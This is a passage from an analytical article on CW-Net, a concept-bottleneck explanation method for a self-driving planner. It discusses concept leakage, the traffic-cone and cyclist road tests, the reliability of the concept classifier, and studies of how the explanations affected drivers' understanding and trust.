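*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of model on two measures of leakage, both zero when the predicted concept values contain no more information than the true ones. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the output and 0.012 for extra information about other concepts. A version that represents concepts as probability distributions scored about twice as high on the first measure and about three times as high on the second. These figures come from one training run of each model, so small differences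 mean little.

The fourth type, an energy-based model, scored almost zero for leakage because it predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts. CW-Net's parallel version could score well for the same reason. Low leakage therefore matters only in a model that has to use its concepts, and that requirement is what encourages leakage.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* describes an experiment showing how little a concept's name can constrain the way a network uses it. The researchers added a placebo to the concepts of a model that flies a simulated aircraft, following another through a series of manoeuvres. In a version not specially trained to prevent the problem, the placebo carried 98.2 percent of the concepts' effect on the controls. The model still flew as accurately as before and identified the real concepts correctly, so neither of the usual checks would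 have revealed the placebo's influence. Each concept in that model was a list of 16 numbers, which leaves more room for hidden information than the single value CW-Net uses for each concept.

### A test of CW-Net's architecture

The same paper tests the original CW-Net architecture, though not on Motional's car. The tests used the aircraft simulator and CarRacing, a simple driving game in which a car follows a track seen from above. For the game, the researchers reused data that the CW-Net team had released, with three concepts: left, right and straight. Julie Shah is an author of both this paper and the CW-Net study.

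The test compares similar moments whose labels differ, such as "straight" and "left". The researchers mix concept values from real moments of both kinds and feed the mixtures to the final stage to measure how much each value changes the output. When the label changes from "straight" to "left", "right" is absent both before and after, so its value should have almost no effect.

In CW-Net, it had about as much effect as the values for "straight" and "left" combined. The table gives the share of the total effect that passed through the concepts present.

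| Simulator | Share expected from an even spread | CW-Net | CCW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, one of three concepts present | 33.3% | 33.1% | 89.8% |
| Aircraft, two of four concepts present | 50.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% |

CW-Net recognised concepts correctly 90 percent of the time in CarRacing, and 91 and 98 percent of the time on the two pairs of aircraft concepts. But its output depended as much on absent concepts as on present ones. An explanation such as "turning left" could therefore describe the road correctly and still leave out two thirds of what determined the controls.

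CW-Net's driving accuracy in the game also suggests leakage. A final stage that received only the true labels could produce just three commands, one for each label. CCW-Net, whose training pushes each value towards 0 or 1, had an average squared error of 0.0419 in steering, throttle and brake. CW-Net's error was 0.0015, about 28 times lower. CW-Net almost certainly achieved the lower error by using the exact sizes of its three values, but the researchers did not test this separately.

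One limit of these findings is that they come from the team that proposed CCW-Net as an improvement on CW-Net. The matched moments also differ in ways the labels don't record, such as how sharp the bend is, which may explain some of the effect. The percentages may not carry over to Motional's planner, which scores candidate trajectories and doesn't set the steering directly. But the result rules out a general claim that this architecture makes the concepts present in a scene the main influence on the output.

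### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before the final stage receives it. In the traffic light example, red and green would both become 1, so the colour could no longer leak through and the car would treat both lights alike. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage, because a classifier could still encode "red" by wrongly switching on an unrelated concept if the improvement in driving outweighed the penalty for the error.

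*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) recovers the lost accuracy with a side channel, a set of extra unnamed values that the model learns on its own. This compromise may be acceptable in a bird classifier, but in CW-Net it would remove the one firm guarantee, because $R'$ would receive information that could not be shown on a screen as a named concept.

Later work tries to keep the bottleneck while reducing the unwanted information that passes through it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the input in the concept values, while preserving what they reveal about the output. In tests on six kinds of concept model and three image collections, leakage fell sharply, accuracy rose, and the models recognised the concepts at least as well as before. The paper also found that leakage harms a model's use of concepts far more than its ability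 to detect them, which fits the results for CW-Net. It is less clear whether the penalty would help with a traffic light, because the light's colour helps to predict the output.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the output. For instance, a planner's designer could prevent "pickup/drop-off" from affecting the score for driving through an intersection. The paper reports that such restrictions reduce leakage, but someone must know the right connections in advance, and a value can still leak through a connection the designer allowed.

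CCW-Net combines special training terms with a final stage in which an absent concept contributes nothing. Most of the increase in the present concepts' share came from this change of architecture. When *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* applied the training terms to CW-Net's own architecture, that share rose only from 33.1 to 37.2 percent in CarRacing and from 50.0 to 51.7 percent for the aircraft, while the driving error grew 18-fold and the flying error nearly doubled. Motional therefore probably couldn't solve the problem by retraining CW-Net with these terms alone.

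With one number per concept, the new architecture controlled the car in the game much less precisely than CW-Net, although both got round the track. With 16 numbers per concept, its error fell to about 0.003, but the share for the present concept fell to 72 percent. The team treats each concept's numbers as a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. A driver can read the length as a percentage, but nobody has named the directions, so part of the original problem remains inside each concept.

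The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers made 10 percent of the aircraft labels wrong, the share for the present concepts dropped from 97.3 to 71.6 percent in a larger version of CCW-Net. The network's accuracy at recognising those concepts hardly changed.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes a theory that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is too small for the information that must pass through it. CW-Net is an extreme case, with eight or ten values to represent everything that could matter on a street. Adding more concepts, such as separate ones for red and green lights, would reduce the need for the existing ones to carry extra information.

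### What ranker accuracy suggests

The evidence of leakage is indirect for Motional's own planner. The first CW-Net preprint reports a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 and 0.95 on its two datasets. The name fits the trajectory loss, so these figures are most likely the share of scenes in which CW-Net and the black-box planner choose the same trajectory.

That is remarkably high for eight or ten concepts, several of which the classifier recognised poorly, and even more so if the labels are the same for all 146 candidates, as the preprint's definitions suggest. If the classifier reproduced such labels perfectly, $R'$ would match the black-box planner only by chance, in one scene out of 146 (0.7 percent).

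Perhaps the team labelled each candidate separately, so that a trajectory that stops counts as "stopped". In the first dataset, a candidate can have one of three steering labels and one of two speed labels, plus yes/no labels for being near another vehicle and for approaching a stopped one. The intersection label would normally be the same for every candidate, so it adds no combinations. This gives at most 24 combinations for 146 candidates, or about six candidates per combination. With perfect labels, $R'$ could find the right group, but its choice within that group would be a guess.

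A ranker accuracy above 0.9 seems to require information from the exact values, which the yes-or-no definitions leave out. This is an inference from the definitions, not a finding of the CW-Net study. It would also hold if the accuracy figure measured agreement with the human driver, because the ranker would still have to pick one trajectory out of 146.

The inference doesn't show that the extra information is harmful. "Approaching stopped vehicle" may be higher for a candidate that would reach the vehicle sooner, which a driver would find natural. It may instead be higher for any candidate the black-box planner scores poorly, which would make it a second planner score with a misleading name. Ranker accuracy can't distinguish the two. Motional could measure how much that accuracy depends on the exact values by training a reward layer on the true labels alone and seeing how far accuracy falls.

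### From the values to the reasons

Even without any leakage, the numbers on the screen wouldn't be enough to identify the reason for a choice, because they describe only the winning candidate. If $R'$ were a simple weighted sum, the advantage of the winner $a$ over a rival $b$ would be

$$r'_a-r'_b=\sum_j w_j\,(c_{a,j}-c_{b,j})$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of concept $j$. The screen shows neither the rival's values, $c_{b,j}$, nor the weights.

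Suppose the planner chooses "stop" over "proceed", and the screen shows "bike" and "pedestrian" both at 50 percent. For "proceed", both values are 90 percent. If the weights are −1 for "bike" and 0 for "pedestrian", the planner stops because of the cyclist. If the weights are reversed, it stops because of the pedestrian. In both cases "stop" scores −0.5 and "proceed" scores −0.9, so the choice and the display are the same. A driver therefore can't tell from the display what the car will do once the cyclist has gone.

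The small number of concepts makes this gap easy to close. Eight concepts have only 256 combinations and ten have 1,024, so SHAP could calculate exactly, rather than estimate, how much each concept contributed to the winner's lead over the runner-up. SHAP is a post-hoc method, but here it would analyse the actual last step of the decision, using named inputs. The result would still be reliable only to the extent that the names describe those inputs accurately.

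### Whose reasons the screen shows

The causal guarantee applies only to CW-Net's imitation of the underlying model. However, the 2024 preprint presents CW-Net as a way to explain black-box planners, and MIT News describes its output as explanations of "the underlying model's decisions".

If ranker accuracy measures how often the two planners agree, they choose different trajectories in 5 or 6 percent of scenes. Many of these differences must be trivial, since neighbouring candidates can be almost identical and the planners drove almost equally well in simulation. But at ten choices a second, 5 percent would mean a disagreement every two seconds on average. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether serious disagreements are concentrated in the unusual situations that people most want explained.

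Different causes can also lead CW-Net and the black-box planner to the same choice. If the black-box planner stops at large puddles, for example, the trajectory loss rewards CW-Net for stopping there too. CW-Net has no concept for puddles, so its classifier could learn to raise "approaching stopped vehicle" near water. The screen would then correctly show the value that made CW-Net stop, but that value would be a false explanation of why the black-box planner stops.

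Tomov writes that in the traffic cone test, the display showed the experimental planner "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle. But the phantom vehicle could have come from either the frozen parts of the original planner or the classifier that CW-Net added. Replaying the recording through the original planner would show whether it also stopped, but not whether it stopped for the same reason.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that simplifying a network so that people can understand it inevitably makes the result less faithful to the original. CW-Net is in effect a simplified copy that also drives the car. This is an advantage for the people in the car, because CW-Net is the planner they need to understand.

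### Two kinds of "what if"

People often want an explanation so that they can answer a hypothetical question. CW-Net's wiring lets them work out what the planner would do if its value for "pedestrian" were zero. This is easy to confuse with what the car would do if there were no pedestrian, which they can't work out from the wiring.

Suppose a van has stopped to let a pedestrian cross, and the car is behind the van. The score for stopping is 0, and the score for proceeding is

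$$1-0.5\,(\text{pedestrian})-1.5\,(\text{approaching stopped vehicle})$$

The concepts for the pedestrian and the stopped van both have the value 1, so proceeding scores −1 and the car stops. If an engineer sets "pedestrian" to 0, proceeding scores −0.5 and the car still stops. This change doesn't reveal the pedestrian's effect on the decision, because the van stopped only because of the pedestrian. Without the pedestrian, both values would have been 0, proceeding would have scored 1, and the car would have driven on.

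*Causal Concept Embedding Models* (2024) criticises ordinary concept bottlenecks for capturing only "direct counterfactual dependence". These bottlenecks treat every concept as a separate cause of the output and ignore how concepts affect one another. Researchers have responded with models that arrange concepts in a graph, so that "pedestrian" can influence "approaching stopped vehicle" as well as the final choice. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) bases such a graph on a model of the real-world mechanisms behind the data, because a network trained without such a model can't distinguish a real cause from a coincidence in the recordings.

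A causal graph would help with the van only if its arrows were correct. It would also have to describe the street, which is a much bigger task than describing the planner. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* limits its claims to the effect of concepts on the model's output and leaves causes outside the model to later work. For a question about one recorded stop, a simulator may be more practical, because an engineer can delete the pedestrian, let the van drive on, and rerun the whole planner.

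### Changing a value by hand

The most direct check on CW-Net's explanations is to change a concept value and see whether the planner changes its choice. For a stop that the screen appeared to attribute to "approaching stopped vehicle", an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Recover the concept values of all 146 candidates from the recording.
2. Replace "approaching stopped vehicle" for each candidate with the value of a similar candidate in a similar scene that had no stopped vehicle.
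3. Recompute the scores and note whether another trajectory wins.
4. Repeat this with each of the other concepts, to see whether any of them changes the choice as easily.
5. Restore the original values and make small changes that shouldn't alter their meaning, such as from 0.98 to 0.90.

If step 3 makes the car proceed and step 4 doesn't, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" was decisive. Step 5 checks for leakage. If the planner switches between stopping and proceeding because a concept went from 98 to 90 percent, it is using information beyond what the concept's name describes. The replacement values should come from real scenes because $R'$ wasn't trained on combinations that don't occur, so its response to them could be arbitrary.

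Even if a concept's value determined the car's decision, a puddle might have triggered that value instead of the stopped vehicle. To rule that out, the engineer also has to change the scene and check that the value depends only on the stopped vehicle.

In the road tests that Tomov and MIT News describe, the researchers removed the cone from the street, but neither account mentions anyone overwriting a concept value to see whether the choice changed. The calculation is quick enough for Motional to run this check after every stop that its engineers can't explain.

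## When a faithful explanation is mistaken or incomplete

Suppose an engineer runs that check on a stop and finds that the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" decided it. The explanation on the screen was then faithful, but there may still have been no vehicle on the road. Because of the wiring, a reading of 80 percent for that concept guarantees that the value was high and went into the planner's score, but not that a vehicle has stopped ahead. People in the car will probably conclude both, because the concept's name describes the street.

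### The stop beside the traffic cone

In one track test in the first preprint, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was in front of it. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the planner was matching the scene to training scenes with that label, in which drivers normally stop. When they removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, and the concept's value changed in a similar way.

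To measure how alike the two stops were, the team used the L2 distance. This takes the difference between two recordings at each moment, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-y_t)^2}$$

The preprint's "L2 similarities" are distances, so a smaller number means a closer match and zero means that the recordings are identical. The team also time-warped the recordings, stretching or compressing them so that corresponding moments lined up. If the car's speed was 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres per second in one run and 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in another, the car braked the same way but one moment later in the second run. Warping removes that delay, so the distance becomes zero. For the two stops, the distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

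The car still stopped there after the cone was removed, which disproved the driver's idea. The similarity figures are weaker evidence for the idea that replaced it. Two runs of the same car over the same stretch of road would probably look alike whatever made it stop. Random events may include a lot of driving without stops, so a large average distance is to be expected. Stops with a known cause, such as a real vehicle ahead, would have made a better comparison. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the team gives a single baseline for a probability and a speed, which have different units.

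The classifier could also have raised the concept's value because the car was already slowing. A car starts to brake some time before it stops, so a peak "shortly before the car stopped" could have come after the braking began. The planner receives the car's recent motion, and in the training recordings a car that is slowing down is often approaching a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues found that, across their tests, the car tended to lose speed when the concept rose above 50 percent, but that would happen whether the concept caused the slowing or the slowing raised the concept. Both could also happen together, since a slight slowing could raise the value, which would lower the scores of the faster candidates and slow the car further.

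The team's explanation is still reasonable. If the planner chose this stop, at least one concept value must have led to the choice, and the one that peaked is the obvious candidate.

Kenny and colleagues attribute the phantom vehicle to the planner, not the perception system. The dashboard included a map of the objects that the perception system had detected, so the researchers could see whether it had reported a vehicle that wasn't there. If it had, the planner would have reacted correctly to a false report, and the engineers would have had to repair the perception system.

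The correction may have helped the driver less than it helped the engineers. A driver can see a cone coming, so "It stops for cones" was easy to use even though it was wrong. "It sometimes detects vehicles that don't exist" is closer to the truth, but the driver can't use it to predict where the car will stop next, and the only warning is the rising value on the screen.

### How often the readings were right

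The cone case was not an isolated error. Kenny and colleagues tested the concept classifier on recordings that it had not seen in training, and the first preprint gives four averages:

| Measure | Average | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | The share of all the classifier's judgements that were right |
| Precision | 23% | When the classifier reported a concept, how often the label was there |
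| Recall | 77% | When the label was there, how often the classifier reported the concept |
| F1 score | 0.31 | Precision and recall combined, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) |

The formula for the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The result stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't earn a good score by reporting every concept all the time. Individual concepts ranged from 0.82 for "slow" to 0.00 for "bike". "Slow" is an easy concept, because the planner receives the car's speed as an input.

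The concept in the cone case, "approaching stopped vehicle", had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.89. The table uses an invented example of 2,000 scenes, 100 of which have a stopped vehicle ahead, to show how far a reading can be trusted at those rates. Its other figures are calculated from these two totals and the measured rates.

| | Classifier reports the concept | Classifier doesn't report it |
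|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 89 | 11 |
| No stopped vehicle ahead | 356 | 1,544 |

When the classifier reports a stopped vehicle, it is right in 89 of 445 scenes, or 20 percent. That is still some evidence of a stopped vehicle, because only 5 percent of all the scenes have one. A low reading is a far more reliable guide to what is on the road, since only 11 of the 1,555 scenes without a report, or 0.7 percent, have a stopped vehicle ahead.

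The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for rare situations. The classifier is right in 82 percent of these scenes, but a classifier that never reported a stopped vehicle would be right in 95 percent.

A high rate of false alarms can be a deliberate choice. *Phantom braking in automated vehicles* explains unexpected braking with signal detection theory, which studies how to decide whether something is there when the evidence is uncertain. A system that needs less evidence before it reacts will catch more real hazards but react to more false ones. In a car, this avoids some accidents but causes unnecessary braking, which can lead to rear-end collisions. The tradeoff is different for a display, because if four out of five reports of a stopped vehicle are false, a driver may stop looking at the screen and miss the true one.

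Precision and recall describe what the screen shows better than they describe how the planner chooses. Calculating them requires a threshold, usually 50 percent, above which a reading counts as a report. The reward layer has no threshold and uses the exact value, so readings of 51 and 99 percent count the same in the accuracy figures but can lead to different choices on the road. Through concept leakage, the exact values can also carry information that the labels don't, which is one reason CW-Net could drive about as well as the original planner despite such poor concept scores.

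In other concept bottlenecks, concept errors are more closely linked to decisions. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built one that recognises traffic signs from concepts such as colour, shape and symbol. Their model turns each concept value into a yes or no before the final stage uses it, so the final stage receives every error in the concept scores. They propose such scores as evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. CW-Net's scores would be harder to use this way, because the reward layer might not rely on what the concept names describe even if the scores were good, and the car might still drive well when they are bad.

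MIT News describes the classifier as accurate, so it may have improved after these 2024 figures. However, The Rundown AI reports that the validation results in the published paper's supplement still show classification errors, and concludes that a readable label "does not establish what is actually happening on the road".

### Whether a bad score is informative

Kenny and colleagues argue that the poor separation of concepts in these figures is itself informative. The classifier works from the planner's own frozen numbers. If it can't tell scenes with a cyclist from scenes without one, the reason may be that those numbers don't encode the difference. In that case, the original planner can't tell the scenes apart either, and the bad score reveals a blind spot in the planner.

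This is plausible, but the classifier can fail for other reasons. It is a small network, so it may be unable to extract information that the planner's numbers contain in a complicated form. The dataset may have too few examples of a rare concept. The classifier is also trained to help reproduce the planner's choices, which can make its values match the labels less closely.

An engineer could separate these possibilities by training a larger classifier on the same numbers, using only the labels. If it recognised cyclists well, the numbers contain the information and the first classifier caused the bad score. If it failed, the engineer could train another classifier directly on the planner's inputs. Success would mean that the planner receives the information but loses it before computing those numbers. Another failure would suggest missing inputs, bad labels or too little data.

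Students at Carnegie Mellon University faced a similar problem with RAP, a driving model that uses camera images. When they inserted stop signs, school zone signs and speed limit signs into the images, the planned path hardly changed. Inserting signs unrelated to traffic had the same effect. This could mean that the model's encoder, the part that turns images into internal numbers, did not register the signs, or that the planner did not use that information. The path alone could not show which explanation was right, so the students compared the encoder's numbers with and without the signs.

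The reply is stronger for CW-Net than for the black-box planner. If no concept value distinguishes cyclists, CW-Net's reward layer can't respond to them as cyclists, even if the frozen numbers do distinguish them. The black-box planner received all of those numbers and might have used the information that the classifier failed to extract.

The reply also works better for some false alarms than for others. If the planner brakes for an empty road exactly as it does for a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" fairly describes how it treats both scenes. If the concept's value rises but the car drives on normally, the false alarm may be only a classifier error. Average precision counts both as the same mistake. Motional could count them separately by checking how often a false alarm came with a change in the planned path.

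### The cyclist whom the planner ignored

In the cyclist test, the reading was low and the car stopped anyway. The driver drove manually toward a cyclist and switched on self-driving on the way. The car's speed at that moment determined its speed afterward, so the researchers told the driver to choose a speed that felt safe. This made the speed a rough measure of the driver's caution.

The car reliably stopped for the cyclist in the first round of tests, and nothing in its behaviour gave the driver reason to doubt the planner. But the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds, moving from a running start far back to a standstill closer to the cyclist.

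Kenny and colleagues' later analysis of the tests found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety systems overruled it.

The driver's caution was justified, because only the backup was preventing a collision. The driver also became more careful after a series of safe stops, when one would expect a driver to relax. But this was one experienced driver, with a researcher and an engineer in the car, and no second driver repeated the tests without the display. The change may be partly due to the attention everyone in the car was paying to the screen.

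The reading raised a correct suspicion about the planner, but it did not reveal what caused the stop, because the backup system acts outside the planner. The dashboard also showed the planned trajectory as a green line on the map of detected objects. A green line that runs through a cyclist is clearer evidence of a dangerous plan than a low percentage, and it requires no concept classifier. A warning light for the backup system would also have helped, because the driver would have known after the first stop that the planner had not chosen to stop.

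### What a low reading can prove

A low reading is good evidence that a concept is absent only if the classifier usually gives a high reading when the concept is present. In validation, the "bike" classifier had an accuracy of 0.21, a precision that rounds to 0.00 and a recall of 0.42. These figures imply that fewer than one example in a hundred was labeled as having a cyclist. Since nearly all the examples had no cyclist and the classifier was wrong 79 percent of the time, it must have reported a cyclist in almost four out of five examples without one, compared with only 42 percent of the examples that had one.

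Taken literally, a low reading for "bike" was a weak sign that a cyclist was there. With so few cyclists in the data, the 42 percent may be far from the true rate, and nobody should use a low reading to infer that a cyclist is present. But there is no sign in the figures that the classifier had learned to recognise cyclists. That is the expected result if the planner received no usable information about them.

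The scores are also hard to reconcile with the road test. A classifier that reports cyclists in most scenes should have given some high readings on the track, whether or not a cyclist was present, but its readings never reached 1 percent. The team may have used a different version of the classifier in the car, or calculated the scores with a threshold far below 50 percent.

Either way, the low reading on the track could not show whether the planner was ignoring this cyclist. That would require the reading to be higher when the planner does take a cyclist into account, and there is no sign that it ever was. A planner could also avoid cyclists through another concept. For example, if "pedestrian" responded to anyone outside a vehicle, the car could stop correctly for a cyclist while "bike" stayed near zero. The driver drew the right conclusion, but a planner that handled cyclists well might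 have produced the same reading.

A simple control test would have made the "close to cyclist" reading more useful. Before relying on it, the team could have run the classifier on recordings with cyclists and checked that the value rose. A display could then leave out any concept that failed the test, or mark it as unavailable. A reading of zero percent calls for a very different level of caution from a notice that the system can't detect cyclists, and only the notice is safe to act on without further investigation.

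The cause of the failure is also not entirely clear. The preprint's account of the road tests attributes it to the missing inputs, but its conclusion suggests that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight, didn't work. These causes call for different repairs, since more training scenes won't help if the planner receives no information about cyclists. The Rundown AI's account of the published paper supports the missing-inputs explanation, as it describes a planner that was "not configured to consume cyclist inputs".

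### A failure outside the concepts

Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth event from the road because the trajectory generator had failed. The concept values can't reveal such a failure because they only help to rank the candidate trajectories. The screen would still have shown percentages for the best of the bad candidates, and the driver couldn't have told from them that they were irrelevant to the failure.

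Leaving the event out makes sense in a study of whether explanations of the planner's scoring help people, but it makes the other three events weaker evidence of how often CW-Net explains a strange stop. A driver can't leave out the events that the method doesn't cover, or recognise them from the concept values.

An engineer might hope to detect a generator failure from the scores, expecting every candidate to score badly when none is suitable. This isn't reliable, because training only compares the candidates in a scene with one another. Adding the same number to every score, such as 5, leaves the probabilities unchanged:

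$$\frac{e^{r_i+5}}{\sum_j e^{r_j+5}}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The overall level of the scores therefore has no fixed meaning. A better test would be to record the path a skilled driver takes through the same scene and measure its distance from the nearest candidate. If even the nearest candidate is far away, the problem is in the generator, regardless of the concepts.

### Why the concept fired

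The cone case leaves open what made the planner detect a vehicle at that spot. Kenny and colleagues admit that CW-Net "cannot explain why it believes so". Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause, but the trigger could still have been another nearby object, a map feature or the way the car approached.

An engineer could continue the search in the recording by deleting objects one at a time from the planner's input and checking whether the concept value falls. This would be a post-hoc explanation of the classifier, so the usual cautions about such methods would still apply. But a single named value is easier to investigate than the whole decision.

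Kenny and colleagues suggest combining CW-Net's types of situation with the individual examples that their earlier PW-Net used. The screen could then show "approaching stopped vehicle" together with the training scenes that the planner's numbers match most closely. If all these scenes had a wall close to the lane, the engineer would know to test walls next. The examples would not prove that the wall was the trigger, because the scenes might have other things in common.

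### What engineers can do with the readings

A mistaken explanation can be more useful to an engineer than a correct one. If the screen shows a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the engineer has something to investigate, whereas a correct display means only that the planner is probably working. An engineer who forms a wrong hypothesis usually has to do just one more run on the track, while a driver may have to act on it at once.

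The readings are most useful next to an independent record of the street. The perception system already lists the position and type of every road user it detects, and a program can apply the concept definitions to that list while the car drives. Comparing the result with the concept values would narrow down where a fault lies:

| What is on the street | What perception lists | Concept reading | Where to look first |
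|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist | A cyclist | "Bike" low | The planner's inputs, its training data or the concept classifier |
| No vehicle ahead | No vehicle ahead | "Approaching stopped vehicle" high | The planner's encoders or the concept classifier |
| No vehicle ahead | A stopped vehicle | "Approaching stopped vehicle" high | The perception system |
| A stopped vehicle | A stopped vehicle | "Approaching stopped vehicle" high, but the planned path doesn't slow | The reward layer or the trajectory generator |

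An automatic comparison of this kind would have flagged the cyclist on the first run, without a driver having to notice that a number stayed low. It would also have produced many harmless alerts, because the 2024 classifier was often wrong. Engineers would have to limit the comparison to moments when the car did something unexpected or a safety system overrode the planner.

The table is only a starting point. To confirm a suspicion, engineers can replay the scene in simulation and replace one component at a time with an ideal substitute, such as a perfect list of the objects on the street. If the car still stops with perfect perception, the cause is in a later component.

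Costa de Araujo and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign. They describe the sign by its white colour, triangular shape and construction symbol. If the system misses a sign, engineers can see which of these features it got wrong and look for the weakness there. This narrows the search more than CW-Net's "Approaching stopped vehicle" does, because each concept is a visible feature of the sign rather than a whole situation.

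Tomov writes that the explanation in the cone case helped the researchers "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but doesn't describe the repair. In the cyclist case, the missing inputs suggest that engineers would have to add cyclist features to the planner's inputs and retrain the parts that CW-Net keeps frozen, then retrain the concept classifier and reward layer. Afterwards, the "close to cyclist" reading should rise as the car approaches a cyclist, and the planned trajectory should stop short of the cyclist without the backup. If only the reading rises, the classifier has learned to recognise cyclists but the planner hasn't learned to avoid them.

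## What explanations did for people's understanding and trust

The title of the CW-Net paper claims that explanations improve people's mental models of self-driving cars. The team tested this in several online studies and on the track. People in the car rely on these models to make sense of a puzzling stop, because they see it only once, while an engineer can replay it to find the cause.

A driver's mental model of the car, which includes beliefs such as "it stops for traffic cones," lasts from one drive to the next. Situational awareness concerns the present moment. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The situation includes the car's abilities and its reasons for acting, as well as the traffic. In the cyclist test, a fully aware driver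 would have perceived the cyclist, understood that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, and projected that the car would keep going until something else stopped it.

Well-placed trust means relying on the car where it drives well and being ready to take over where it doesn't. A driver who takes over at every junction trusts the car too little if it handles junctions perfectly.

### Understanding, prediction and safety

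A person can understand a car without being able to predict what it will do, as happened with the driver in the cone test. The reverse is also common, as when a regular passenger knows that the car always brakes at a certain corner but has no idea why.

Neither kind of knowledge makes anyone safer unless it changes what the person does. Suppose an unnecessary takeover costs $c$, in lost time and annoyance, and a failure that the driver doesn't prevent costs $L$. A driver who puts the chance of failure at $p$ should take over when

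$$pL>c$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times $c$, the threshold is 0.1 percent. An explanation that corrects the driver's estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent improves understanding, but the driver should take over either way. A correction from 0.01 percent to 1 percent crosses the threshold, so it could prevent a crash.

Understanding, prediction and safety therefore need different measurements. The CW-Net team measured understanding and prediction online. Its closest measure of safety was the speed at which one driver on the track chose to switch on self-driving.

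### The first online study

For the November 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues asked 120 people about three events from the road tests: the stop beside the traffic cone, the stops near parked cars, and the cyclist. In each event, the safety driver had formed a belief about the car that the team considered wrong, for example that the cone had made it stop. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's belief from 1 to 7. One group received CW-Net's explanation, while the other read only that the car had learned to drive from human demonstrations.

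The average rating was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it. To express the size of such a gap, researchers often use Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, $s$:

$$d=\frac{5.46-3.37}{s}=1.58$$

This implies a spread of about 1.3 points. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. If the ratings in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, then about 87 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person from the control group would have agreed with the driver more than one from the explanation group would. With 120 people, an effect of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

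Among people who saw the explanation, the average response was only slightly on the disagreement side of the scale's midpoint of 4. Many may have gone from accepting the driver's belief to being unsure. The average could also reflect a split between people who rejected the belief outright and people who ignored the explanation.

The control text was a weak baseline for CW-Net. Its statement that "the car learned from human demonstrations" is true but doesn't explain why the car stopped at this spot. The control group therefore had only the driver's theory, while the CW-Net group also had a rival one. Some of the gap between the groups may come from having any rival theory, even an irrelevant one. A third group that saw an irrelevant concept on the screen, such as "intersection" in the cone case, would have shown how much.

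Another difficulty is that the driver was wrong every time, so someone who responded to explanations by doubting whatever the driver believed would look well informed. To tell doubt from understanding, the study also needed events in which the driver was right and the explanation supported the driver. If people with explanations then rated true beliefs 6 on average and false ones 3.4, the explanations would have helped them tell the two apart, whereas an average of 3.4 for both would mean the explanations had only made them sceptical.

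The study also measured people's beliefs about why the car stopped, not their predictions of what it would do. A person who no longer blames the cone should expect the car to stop without it, but people often hold a belief without working out what follows from it. Kenny and colleagues could have asked participants directly what the car would do once the cone was gone.

### An explanation that was wrong

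Online participants also rated the fourth event, which Kenny and colleagues left out because the trajectory generator had failed. Their ratings shifted even though the concept shown was not the real cause of what the car did.

The fourth event matters for the case for built-in concepts, and it raises a problem for the rest of the study. In the three main events, the shift away from the driver's belief counts as an improvement because the team had independent reasons to think the belief was wrong. In the fourth event, an explanation that missed the cause also changed people's beliefs. The participants apparently had no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, so the size of the shift mostly measures how plausible the explanations were.

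This was one event, and the team did not design it as a test of false explanations. The explanation may have been causally faithful in the paper's narrow sense, which would mean that even a causally faithful explanation can persuade people of the wrong cause.

The explanation for the parked-cars event came from the parallel version, so one of the three explanations behind the average of 3.37 was post hoc. That average therefore can't count as evidence for built-in concepts in particular.

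### Experts, non-experts and Las Vegas

In the later online studies, people had to predict the car's behaviour, which is closer to what a driver needs. The Rundown AI reports two of these studies from the published paper. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and its analysis covered 99 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. The researchers reported better predictions with CW-Net, including for surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News says that the explanations "significantly improved" people's ability to predict the car's behaviour.

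A statistically significant improvement in prediction is one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce, but it can still be modest. If each of the 99 people saw only one kind of display, with about half in each group, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations would have been significant, and that is a quarter of the effect in the first study. Neither account reports how big the improvement was, though even a small one could be worth more than a large change in stated belief.

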